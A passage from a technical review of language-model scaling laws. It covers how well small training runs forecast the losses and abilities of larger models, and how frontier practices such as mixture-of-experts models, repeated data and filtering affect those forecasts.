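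Small details of a test can also determine whether its scores look predictable. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in the Gadre study but followed a clean trend in a study by Magnusson and colleagues. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the Magnusson models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range, while the more varied Gadre models showed one.

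The relationship between loss and accuracy also depends on the text used to measure loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, models trained on two different datasets followed the same loss-to-accuracy curve on HellaSwag, but when they used computer code, one dataset appeared much better than the other. A developer using such curves to choose training data could therefore choose differently depending on the text used to measure loss.

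### Giving small models hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues get information from small models that cannot do a task by giving them help with each problem and measuring how accuracy changes with the amount of help. For Delphi, the help came from a stronger "teacher" model, Llama 3.1 8B, which was given the worked solution. Before each token, the experimenters multiplied the teacher's scores for the possible next tokens by a hint level H and added the results to the scores of the model under test. At H = 0, the model works without help.

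More help turned out to affect accuracy in much the same way as more compute. The team therefore fitted a single S-shaped law to both:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃))

Here σ is the standard S-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1. F is a floor for models that almost always fail, and L and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve. Data from the small models at many hint levels determine the curve's shape. Setting H to zero then gives a forecast for a large model without hints.

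The largest Delphi model, trained with 10²³ FLOPs, solved 25.9 percent of the GSM8K problems. Models below 10²² FLOPs solved at most about 2 percent. The hinted law, fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points, a 1,000-fold extrapolation in compute. An ordinary S-shaped law fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points. The ordinary law overshot when fitted to just the three smallest models.

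The hinted law also succeeded with other choices of models. Over nine fits that included more and more of the suite, its average error was 3.3 points and its largest was 6.6. But the method needed several runs with different random seeds at most compute budgets. With only the original Delphi runs, most of which had one seed, the average error rose to 10.2 points, not much better than the ordinary law's.

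A simpler version shows the model part of a written solution and needs no teacher. The team made one forecast by cutting the solution short and another by hiding some of its words, then averaged the two. Across Delphi and four families of finished models, these forecasts were more accurate than the ordinary law in 17 of 19 comparisons. In one comparison, the ordinary law predicted a score near 100 percent for a model that scored 12 percent, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points. On Delphi, however, one method's forecasts were much too low in long extrapolations and the other's were much too high, so the accuracy of the average depended on their errors canceling.

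The results are strong evidence that small models contain more information about later abilities than is visible in their raw scores. They are weaker evidence that the method can forecast scores in advance, because the team knew the large models' scores when it designed the method. The method also needs worked solutions, which may not exist for the hardest problems. The study is not fully independent of Marin, because Liang, one of Marin's founders, co-wrote it.

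### Which developer claims are supported

Meta's claim that the two-step method can forecast multiple-choice scores has good support, though the accuracy varies between tests. The OLMo ladder reproduced this kind of forecast on other models and with public data. A developer using the method on a new test could expect an error of a few points, but on some tests the error could be 10 to 20 percent of the score. Fluctuations in the small models' losses give some indication of which tests will have these larger errors.

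OpenAI's claim about coding is plausible for problems that its small models sometimes solved. Apple's direct law was off by only 1.7 points on HumanEval, but over a much smaller extrapolation. The hinted forecast worked for mathematics over a 1,000-fold extrapolation, but it used information that OpenAI's method did not. Neither result tests OpenAI's law over the range that OpenAI reported.

The broader claim that developers can predict a model's abilities before training it has much less support. Ordinary scaling laws fail for abilities that small models lack entirely, including any dangerous ones. Hinted laws might help if someone can write or obtain solutions to the relevant tasks. Marin or another open developer could test them fairly by publishing a hinted forecast, with an error range, before its next large model finishes training.

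## How far a law fitted at small budgets can be extended

The most accurate loss forecast that outsiders can check was for Marin's largest Delphi model, at 10²³ FLOPs. The largest current models take thousands of times as much compute. Even if a developer keeps the same recipe at every scale, a law that holds over one range of compute may fail at larger budgets, or its constants may be too uncertain for a useful forecast.

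### The distance to the largest models

In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Companies rarely disclose their compute, so larger runs may exist. The runs behind the published laws are far smaller:

| Run | Compute (FLOPs) | Factor still to cover to 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run by Porian and colleagues | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 6 million |
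| Largest run in Delphi's fit | 3 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 million |
| Largest run in Llama 3's fit | 10²² | 50,000 |
| Largest Cerebras-GPT model | 2.3 × 10²² | 22,000 |
| Largest Delphi model | 10²³ | 5,000 |
| Largest Llama 3 model | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 13 |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute would take about five years to grow from the level of Delphi's largest run to that of Grok 4.

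Li and colleagues found that researchers do not agree on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can be extended and stay accurate, or on how wide a range of compute the fitted runs should span. The largest model in each paper they surveyed had between 10 million and about 7 billion parameters. Most papers that reported how many data points they fitted a law to used fewer than 50.

### Random error and the irreducible loss

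Chance variation between runs is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues use a standard result from linear regression to show how an error in one run affects a forecast. If a law is a straight line through the logarithms of compute and loss, each run's error reaches the forecast multiplied by this weight:

weight = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u − ū)/S

K is the number of runs, u is the logarithm of a run's compute, ū is the average of u across the runs, and u* is the value of u for the target. S is the sum of the squared differences between each run's u and ū. Suppose a developer trains five models at budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOPs, each ten times the last, and forecasts the loss at 5 × 10²⁶. A 1 percent error in the largest run's loss changes the forecast by 1.5 percent. The same error in the smallest run changes it by 1.1 percent in the opposite direction.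 In the middle run, it changes the forecast by only 0.2 percent. If each loss varies randomly by 0.35 percent, as Dey and colleagues estimated, the typical error in the forecast is about 0.8 percent.

That calculation assumes a straight line. An irreducible loss bends the line, and the bend can be almost invisible in the measured range. Take the Cerebras-GPT law, which has an irreducible loss of 0.5066, and compare it with a curve whose irreducible loss is 1.0:

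L(f) = 1.0 + 0.580 × (f / (2.3 × 10²²))^(−0.1256)

The constants make the two curves meet at 1.1 × 10²¹ and 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the compute of two of the Cerebras models.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Cerebras-GPT law | Curve with irreducible loss 1.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 2.097 | 2.134 | 1.7% |
| 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.849 | 1.849 | 0 |
| 5 × 10²¹ | 1.707 | 1.702 | −0.3% |
| 2.3 × 10²² | 1.580 | 1.580 | 0 |
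| 10²³ | 1.469 | 1.482 | 0.8% |
| 10²⁴ | 1.319 | 1.361 | 3.2% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.02 | 1.17 | 14% |

Between the two points where they meet, the curves differ by no more than a change of random seed might produce. At larger budgets, the Cerebras-GPT law predicts that 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs is enough to reach the loss that the other law predicts for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. If the other law is right, a developer who relied on the Cerebras-GPT law would need about 30 times the compute they expected.

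A smaller run would distinguish the two curves better than a somewhat larger one. At 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs the curves are 1.7 percent apart, twice the gap at 10²³, and the run takes about a thousandth of the compute. Cerebras did train smaller models, and their results count heavily against the alternative curve, which gives a loss of 2.81 for the smallest model when the measured loss was 2.61. But a straight line with no irreducible loss fits all seven models nearly as well as the published law, and it gives a loss of 0.91 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. These two fits differ by about 12 percent at the frontier, even though the models span a 9,000-fold range of compute.

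Small runs used in this way must also be as well trained as the large ones. Suppose the Cerebras-GPT law is true, but a poor learning rate raises the loss of the run at 1.1 × 10²⁰ by 1.7 percent. The curve with an irreducible loss of 1.0 would then fit that run exactly.

### The dispute over small models

Li and colleagues tested how much a law depends on the runs behind it by refitting it to parts of their data. Keeping only models with up to about 100 million parameters greatly changed the best ratio of text to model size. They also tried other subsets of the runs recovered from DeepMind's plot, such as those with low or high ratios. Across the subsets, the estimated best model size for Llama 3's budget ranged from about 200 billion to about 3 trillion parameters.

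Lourie and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that researchers have found laws fitted to small models unreliable, but attribute the unreliability to poor tuning. They fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. For each size, they trained models with many random combinations of seven settings, including learning rate and batch size, and kept the lowest loss for each amount of text.

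The result depended strongly on how many combinations the team tried at each model size. With 4, there was no recognizable law, and with 16 the team could not estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. In the fullest search, the typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.0045 bits per character, a measure of loss that does not depend on how a model divides text into tokens.

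Small models need a longer search because good settings are rarer for them. About 8 percent of the random combinations of settings brought a 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28 percent at 134 million parameters. A researcher who tries four combinations has a 72 percent chance of missing that range with the smaller model and 27 percent with the larger. Too little tuning therefore raises the smallest models' losses the most and makes the fitted law too steep.

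A search of this kind is practical at small scale. If the amount of text grows in proportion to model size, training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training about 65,000 models with 4 million. Most earlier studies searched much less. Li and colleagues, for example, tuned only the learning rate in their own models.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they extrapolated over very different distances. Lourie and colleagues tested an eightfold increase in model size, or about 64 times the compute, ending near 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The wide range that Li and colleagues found was for a budget about two million times larger. Lourie and colleagues also found their laws unreliable over long extrapolations. When they fitted separate laws to different samples of 128 runs per size, the laws were similar near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible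 loss varied widely. Better tuning makes small runs useful for fitting a law, but it does not make them informative about the level at which loss stops falling.

### Coverage of tokens-per-parameter ratios

A law for L(N, D) also needs runs with different ratios of text to model size. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, analyze what happens without them. If every model trains on k tokens per parameter, then D = kN, and the formula becomes

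L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

The exponents α and β are usually close. If they are equal, the two terms merge into one, and the runs determine only the sum A + B/k^α.

For example, suppose two laws both have E = 1.8 and exponents of 0.35, but one has A = 400 and B = 1,000 and the other has A = 600 and B = 429. At 20 tokens per parameter, they give almost exactly the same loss for a model of any size, including 2.33 for a model with a billion parameters. At 200 tokens per parameter, they give that model losses of 2.19 and 2.27. More runs at 20 tokens per parameter could not show which law is right.

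This problem affects developers who train at one ratio for research and another for release, as Meta did with its smaller Llama 3 models. The merged formula is enough for a forecast that stays at the same ratio.

Kricheli and colleagues also compared experimental designs, using about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. One design used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of text, so the ratios varied more. The second design predicted held-out losses better in 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons and reduced the average error by about a third. It fitted its own training data slightly worse, so the closer fit did not give better predictions. On Wikipedia text, one pair of fits gave exponents for the best model size of 0.36 with fixed ratios and 0.68 with varied ones.

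The 97.3 percent figure overstates the evidence, because the comparisons reuse the same training runs and mostly repeat the curve fitting. The ratios of tokens to parameters are also far below those in normal use. In a preliminary test at 10 to 15 tokens per parameter, the varied design won only 19 of 30 comparisons. When the team selected runs from other groups' public releases, varied subsets won 47 percent of comparisons on the five fully trained releases and 50 percent on all ten. The algebra for a single ratio is convincing, but it is not yet clear that a varied design is better than one with several fixed ratios for larger models.

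The team's test for adequate spread uses only the planned ratios of text to model size and a rough value of the exponent, so a developer can apply it before training. Of 24 published designs, 13 failed. DeepMind's design passed with ratios from 0.04 to 341, but the OLMo ladder failed with ratios from 20 to 200. Most failed by a modest margin, so the laws fitted to them still have some use, although they determine the separate effects of model size and text poorly.

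### Curvature in Pythia and in DeepMind's runs

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, tested how many terms a scaling law should have. They measured loss on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They fitted laws to the five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then used those laws to predict the losses of the models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion.

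| Law | Error on the five small models | Error on the three large models |
|---|---|---|
| Power law alone | 4.7% | 22.0% |
| Power law with a constant | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Expansion with five terms | 2.1% | 33.4% |

The plain power law underestimated the largest model's loss by 0.50. Adding a constant corrected most of the error. Adding more terms improved the fit to the small models but made the forecast worse than the plain power law's, because five model sizes over a narrow range cannot determine five coefficients.

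The constant includes both the irreducible loss and the loss from limited text, which is the same for every Pythia model. Some curvature would appear in Pythia even if text had no irreducible loss. The result is good evidence against extending a plain power law in model size alone, but much weaker evidence about a suite in which text grows along with the models. The error of 6 percent over a ninefold increase in model size is also much larger than Delphi's 0.2 percent over a 300-fold increase in compute, though LAMBADA is a narrower and probably noisier measure.

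Zhao and Ren also used the runs recovered from DeepMind's plot. A power law fitted to the 221 runs with at most 4 billion parameters gave an exponent of 0.67 for the best model size, not far from OpenAI's 0.73. Removing the 16 runs with losses above 3.15 reduced it to 0.56, and including larger models reduced it to 0.48. The loss forecasts changed much less. Removing the 16 runs lowered the average error for 23 larger models from 1.9 to 1.3 percent. A law fitted to small runs can therefore predict loss fairly well and still be a poor guide to dividing compute between model size and training data.

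In their theory, a scaling law can bend when loss falls quickly on some kinds of text and slowly on others. The quick gains account for most of the improvement at small scale, but they shrink as models approach the lowest loss possible on that text. Total loss then falls at a rate closer to that of the slower kinds, so a forecast from small runs is too optimistic.

### Typical errors across published model families

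Most of these studies test one or a few sets of models. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected losses from 485 models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 laws. For each family, they predicted the loss of the largest model from the smaller ones.

The best laws typically had an error of about 4 percent. Guessing that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18 percent, so the laws were informative. But 4 percent is about how much loss fell with each doubling of compute in the Cerebras-GPT suite.

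Choshen and colleagues consider a 4 percent error about the best anyone should expect, partly because earlier work reported differences of up to 3.5 percent between random seeds. Dey and colleagues found only a tenth of that variation, and Delphi's forecast was far more accurate than 4 percent. Some developers of the families in the collection also took much more care than others to keep training settings consistent. Four percent is therefore a reasonable error to expect from an ordinary model family, but one designed to be predictable can do better.

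How far a law was extended mattered less than the quality of individual runs. The team could still predict a Pythia model 34 times as large as the largest one in the fit, but a single anomalous model, such as Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model, could ruin a forecast over a shorter range. Cross-validation, which checks a law by leaving out one fitted model at a time, did not identify such models in advance. The team therefore recommends fitting at least five models, and often prefers several small ones to one large one.

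Choshen and colleagues also recommend using losses from the middle of training runs, although Hoffmann and colleagues warned that these are too high. Including them improved the forecasts considerably, as long as the team discarded losses from roughly the first 10 billion tokens. For Pythia and OPT, this reduced errors from more than 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent. The result helps anyone forecasting a loss from an existing suite, but it does not show that mid-training losses can locate the best split of compute, which depends on much smaller differences in loss.

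### Forecasting values and forecasting rankings

A developer often needs to know only which of two options will be better at large scale. This can be easier than forecasting the loss of either one, because a fault that makes both forecasts 5 percent too high doesn't change their order. But if the options differ by only 1 percent, forecasts with errors of 2 percent may rank them incorrectly.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models can predict which training data will work better for larger ones. They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on 25 text collections, using three random seeds. The ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better collection at 1 billion parameters for about 80 percent of the 300 possible pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If both sizes trained on 100 tokens per parameter, the larger models used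 about 44 times as much compute.

According to Kricheli and colleagues, none of the eight kinds of scaling law tested in *DataDecide* beat this simple ranking by results at one size. They point out a likely reason, which is that all the runs used to fit the laws had the same ratio of text to model size. Another likely reason is that every law adds its own estimation error, while a direct comparison at one size doesn't require extrapolating from fitted constants.

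Rankings of model designs can still change with scale. Lourie and colleagues compared two placements of a transformer's normalization layers, which keep its internal values within a steady range. "Pre-norm" models, with these layers before each main operation, beat "post-norm" models at the sizes tested. When the team let each design have its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves crossed at larger scales and post-norm came out ahead, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both designs shared one irreducible loss. A long-range ranking can thus depend on irreducible loss, the same poorly known constant that affects long-range loss forecasts.

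Evidence about rankings is relevant when a developer claims that a new architecture or data mixture will keep its advantage at larger scale. *DataDecide* supports such claims over a modest increase in scale, though the ranking reversed for about one pair in five. Evidence of this kind cannot confirm a claim like OpenAI's about GPT-4, which concerned the value of the loss.

### From small runs to a frontier forecast

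An argument that a law fitted at small scale predicts the loss of a frontier model needs several premises, and the support for them is uneven:

| Premise | Support from open studies |
|---|---|
| The small runs come close to the lowest loss possible for their size and text | Good after extensive tuning, poor otherwise |
| The small runs cover the ratios of text to model size that the forecast needs | Good for a forecast at the same ratio, weaker for other ratios |
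| The small runs determine the irreducible loss closely enough | Weak |
| Loss follows the same formula all the way to the target | Good up to 10²³ FLOPs, with no clean public test beyond that |
| The large run stays stable | Mixed, since some of Marin's recipes failed only in longer or larger runs |
| The large run uses the same recipe as the small ones | None, because the forecasts assume it |

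Delphi is the best evidence that several of these premises can hold at the same time. Its success makes a sudden change in the law below 10²³ FLOPs unlikely, at least for that recipe. But a forecast that is accurate at 10²³ FLOPs can still be wrong at larger budgets. If the irreducible loss in the earlier example is 0.67 instead of 1.0, and the curve still meets the Cerebras-GPT law at the same two points, the two curves differ by 0.2 percent at 10²³ FLOPs, the size of Delphi's error, but by almost 4 percent at 5 × 10²⁶. A developer relying on the wrong curve could misjudge the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of about 2.6, even if the law itself did not change.

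A closed lab may find extrapolation much easier than outsiders do, because it can fit its law to its own large runs. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, next year's largest run would use only about five times as much compute as this year's. If the Cerebras-GPT law and a curve with an irreducible loss of 1.0 met at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOPs, they would be less than 3 percent apart at 5 × 10²⁶. The difficulty of a 5,000-fold extrapolation is therefore no reason to think a lab's own forecast is inaccurate. But the lab has this advantage only if its earlier large runs used the same recipe as the new one, and developers usually change their data and methods between model generations.

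## Differences between open experiments and frontier pretraining

A scaling law that holds at every compute budget for one training recipe may still be wrong for another. Delphi's law describes dense models trained for a single pass over a public text mixture. It applies to a frontier model only if the same factors determine that model's loss, and closed labs rarely disclose enough for outsiders to tell whether they do.

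### The extrapolator's circle

Philosophers of science know this problem from medicine. Suppose a drug harms rats. To conclude that it will harm people, a researcher must know that the relevant processes work alike in both. But a researcher who knew that much about people might already know what the drug does to them, which would make the rat experiment redundant. *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi, 2021) traces this "extrapolator's circle" to LaFollette and Shanks and to Daniel Steel, who elaborated it.

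Scaling laws have the same difficulty. Comparing a lab's losses at several compute budgets is the surest way to show that its models follow Delphi's law, but anyone with those losses could fit the lab's own law without Delphi.

Steel's proposed solution to the extrapolator's circle is comparative process tracing, in which the researcher learns how a process works in the model case and compares it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. According to *Models and mechanisms*, any such method must justify extrapolation despite relevant differences and with limited information about the target. Khosrowi notes that Steel's method is meant for qualitative claims, such as that one thing affects another. A numerical prediction requires much closer similarity. Khosrowi also treats the circle as a matter of degree, since evidence about the target can make the original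 experiment less relevant without making it useless.

Outsiders who know only the outline of a lab's recipe can therefore have some confidence that its loss falls smoothly with compute, but much less confidence in any particular exponent. Frontier pretraining is most likely to differ from open experiments in the quantities in DeepMind's formula, which assumes that a model has one parameter count, N, that all D training tokens are new, and that tokens are equally useful at every scale. Several common practices break these assumptions.

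### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts (N), the total and the number used per token, because the experts that a token skips add to what the model can learn without adding to the compute per token.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese company Ant Group, used more than 300 models to compare the compute that dense and mixture-of-experts models need to reach the same loss. The ratio of dense to mixture-of-experts compute rose as the share of active experts fell and as the compute budget grew. For a model that activates 3.1 percent of its experts, the paper's scaling law predicts a ratio of more than 7 at 10²² FLOPs.

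The fitted constants imply that for such a model the ratio grows roughly as C^0.10, or by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute. The exponent relating loss to compute is then about 10 percent larger than for dense models. An outsider who applied a scaling law for dense models to this kind of model would overestimate its loss, and the error would grow with scale.

Tian and colleagues tested the prediction by training a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence for the size of the advantage at that budget, but a single pair of models can't show that the advantage grows. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines in theory when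 extra experts mainly change a scaling law's constants without changing its exponents.

Advice on how to split compute between model size and training text transfers better from dense to mixture-of-experts models. The best model size scaled with compute to the power of 0.54 for dense models and 0.51 for mixture-of-experts models, so in both cases model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. But at 10²² FLOPs, under the fitted laws, the best mixture-of-experts model uses 44 percent less computation per token than the best dense model and 1.8 times as much text.

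### Repeated text

A developer who runs short of good text can train on the same text several times, and each pass is called an epoch. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the best-known result, from Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023. They found that training on repeated text for up to about four epochs was almost as good as training on new text, and that the gains from repetition ended at around 40 epochs.

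Under the law that Muennighoff's team fitted, repeated text can lose its value but can never make the model worse. In practice, a model can overfit, which means it learns details of the training text that don't help with new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that loss eventually rose when models with 300 million parameters were trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. It also points out that Muennighoff's team had removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting the law.

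Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models for up to 16 epochs and added a penalty to DeepMind's formula. Its simplest version is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and P sets the strength of the penalty. Larger models incur a larger penalty because they can memorize more of the text.

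The team then asked three laws how best to spend 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs with 500 million unique tokens, using a more flexible version of its own, and trained the model that each one recommended:

| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

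With half the compute and the same text, the best choice under DeepMind's scaling law was 390 million parameters and 8 epochs, which gave a perplexity of 18.95. A developer who then doubled the compute and kept following the law would have got a worse model.

The penalty for repeating data may be much smaller for a frontier developer, because it depends on the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. That ratio is 1.4 for the model recommended by DeepMind's law and 0.026 for the largest Llama 3 model. By the simple formula, the penalty for each extra epoch would therefore be about a fiftieth as large for Llama 3. The penalty also depends on training settings. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut it by about 70 percent.

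### Synthetic and filtered text

Developers can also extend their supply of text by having a model rewrite it. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models at Meta and its partner institutions. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on rephrased pages was no faster than training on ordinary ones, and training only on model-written textbook chapters was worse.

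The benefit of textbook material depended on whether the team scaled up the data or the model. In models with 1 billion parameters, a mixture with one-third textbook material overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens. When the team held the data at 50 billion tokens and extrapolated to larger models, the advantage appeared to shrink. The large speedup for rephrased text was measured against unfiltered ordinary text, which is a weak baseline, so a lab that already filters its web pages well would probably gain less.

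Filtering raises the average quality of the text but reduces the amount, so a developer with enough compute runs out of good text and has to repeat it. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found that the best filter for image-text models became less strict as compute grew. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether language models might eventually do best with no filter.

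One study compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions. One filter kept only 2.1 percent of the text. At low compute the unfiltered sample gave the worst results of the six, but for models with at least 330 million parameters it gave the best results after enough training. Larger samples required more training before this happened. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one epoch on the smallest sample and ten epochs on a sample of 10 billion tokens before unfiltered text gave the best results.

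Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for an archive of 240 trillion tokens, the crossing with one common filter would come near 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4. Two ways of fitting the trend gave similar answers. But the crossing on the 10-billion-token sample came at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of more than a billion and is much less certain than the reversal at small scale.

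Removing a subject from the training text can change a scaling exponent. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that loss on the removed subject fell more slowly with compute in filtered models than in unfiltered ones. If a lab filters out dangerous biology, for example, a scaling law from open experiments might describe its models well on ordinary text but badly on biology.

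### Training far past the compute-optimal point

Developers often train models on well over 20 tokens per parameter to reduce the cost of running them. Mohri and colleagues give DeepSeek V4's ratio as 600, not counting embeddings.

At high ratios of training tokens to parameters, the model's limited size matters more than the limited amount of text. With a budget of 10²⁴ FLOPs and the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to DeepMind's runs, model size accounts for about half of the loss above the irreducible level at 20 tokens per parameter, and nearly four-fifths at 600. Reaching a given loss at 600 takes about 2.8 times as much training compute as at 20. The figures for 600 are extrapolations, since DeepMind's runs went no higher than 341. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a single law that covers both ordinary training and training past this point,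 with separate regimes in which compute, data or model size is the main limit.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, tested how well DeepMind's formula copes outside its usual range. They refitted it to several published sets of runs, each time holding out roughly the tenth that used the most compute:

| Runs | Typical error on the held-out runs |
|---|---|
| DeepMind's own | 2.3% |
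| Up to about 640 tokens per parameter | 3.7% |
| Repeated text | 9.3% |
| New text, with a learning-rate schedule like OpenAI's in 2020 | 9.8% |

The formula still worked fairly well for long training but did much worse with repeated text. The last row shows that a poor schedule can do as much damage as repetition, so the regime alone may not explain the errors. Bryant and Liu also proposed a formula with a separate overfitting term, which had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests. They stress that any fit applies only to one architecture, training distribution and recipe.

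### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

A small experiment is enough to measure how much a new method improves training efficiency if the method saves the same fraction of compute at every budget. If that fraction changes with the budget, a measurement that is accurate at small scale can still overestimate or underestimate the method's value to a frontier lab.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looks for both kinds. It starts from an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. A fivefold gain in efficiency means the new method reaches the same loss with a fifth of the compute.

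The team first changed one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Rotary position encoding, a newer way of representing each token's position, improved it by a factor of 1.44, and changing the learning-rate schedule affected it by less than 5 percent. The gains also overlapped. Four newer components together improved efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

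The next experiment compared a modern transformer with an early version of the transformer and with an LSTM, the older architecture that transformers replaced. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. The team trained models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and chose learning rates separately for each architecture. It then subtracted 1.9, its estimate of the irreducible loss, from the measured loss and fitted a power law to the remainder. The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the early transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

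When two exponents differ, the gain itself follows a power law in the older method's compute:

gain ∝ C^(1 − b_old/b_new)

The gain from changing an LSTM to a modern transformer grows with compute raised to the power of about 0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The team measured a gain of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. They extrapolated a gain of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared.

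Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference between the two transformers as negligible. That is reasonable over the range they measured, but if the exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 held from 10¹⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, the modern version's advantage would roughly triple.

A method's benefit can also depend on scale without the method changing an exponent. The team assumed that DeepMind's formula was true and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following OpenAI's 2020 advice on model size. Under that assumption, the better advice improves compute efficiency by a factor of about 1.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. A careful comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOPs would therefore have found essentially no difference between the two.

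With these changes combined, the team could account for a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 compute levels, but only about a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOPs. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and the better split of compute made up 88 percent of the larger gain.

The total is very uncertain. The largest transformer took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the extrapolation to 2023 spans a more than 10,000-fold increase in compute. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 percent, while keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning transformers at scale than LSTMs, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The measured growth from 7.9 to 29 is much stronger evidence that scale matters than the total is.

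The study counts mixture-of-experts models as a constant gain of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a commentary from August 2026, argues that this gain probably grows with compute too. It cites Tian and colleagues and another study that estimated a gain of 20 at only 10²⁰ FLOPs. The two cited estimates are hard to reconcile, but both imply that the study understates how much of past progress depended on scale.

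A small comparison of transformers and LSTMs would have understated the transformer's advantage at scale, but small experiments can also overstate a method's value. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimizers. The best newer ones were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice, in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A university team working at the smaller size would have overstated their value to a lab.

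A small open experiment gives weak evidence about a lab's claim that a method helps at large scale, whether or not the experiment finds a gain. Open teams can provide stronger evidence by measuring the gain at several compute scales, as Tian's and Wen's teams did. Labs can extend such tests to much larger scales. Josh You of Epoch AI told the AI news site Transformer that labs use a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training recipes (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*).

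### The gap between open-weight and closed models

The performance of finished models gives outsiders indirect evidence of how far frontier recipes have moved ahead. From January to around mid-2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

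Open-weight developers appear to have reached similar scores with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train. Its estimates for two closed models are 11 times as high for GPT-5, released five months earlier, and 86 times as high for Grok 4, though it calls both figures speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148, GPT-5 scored 150 and Grok 4 scored 147, with overlapping error ranges.

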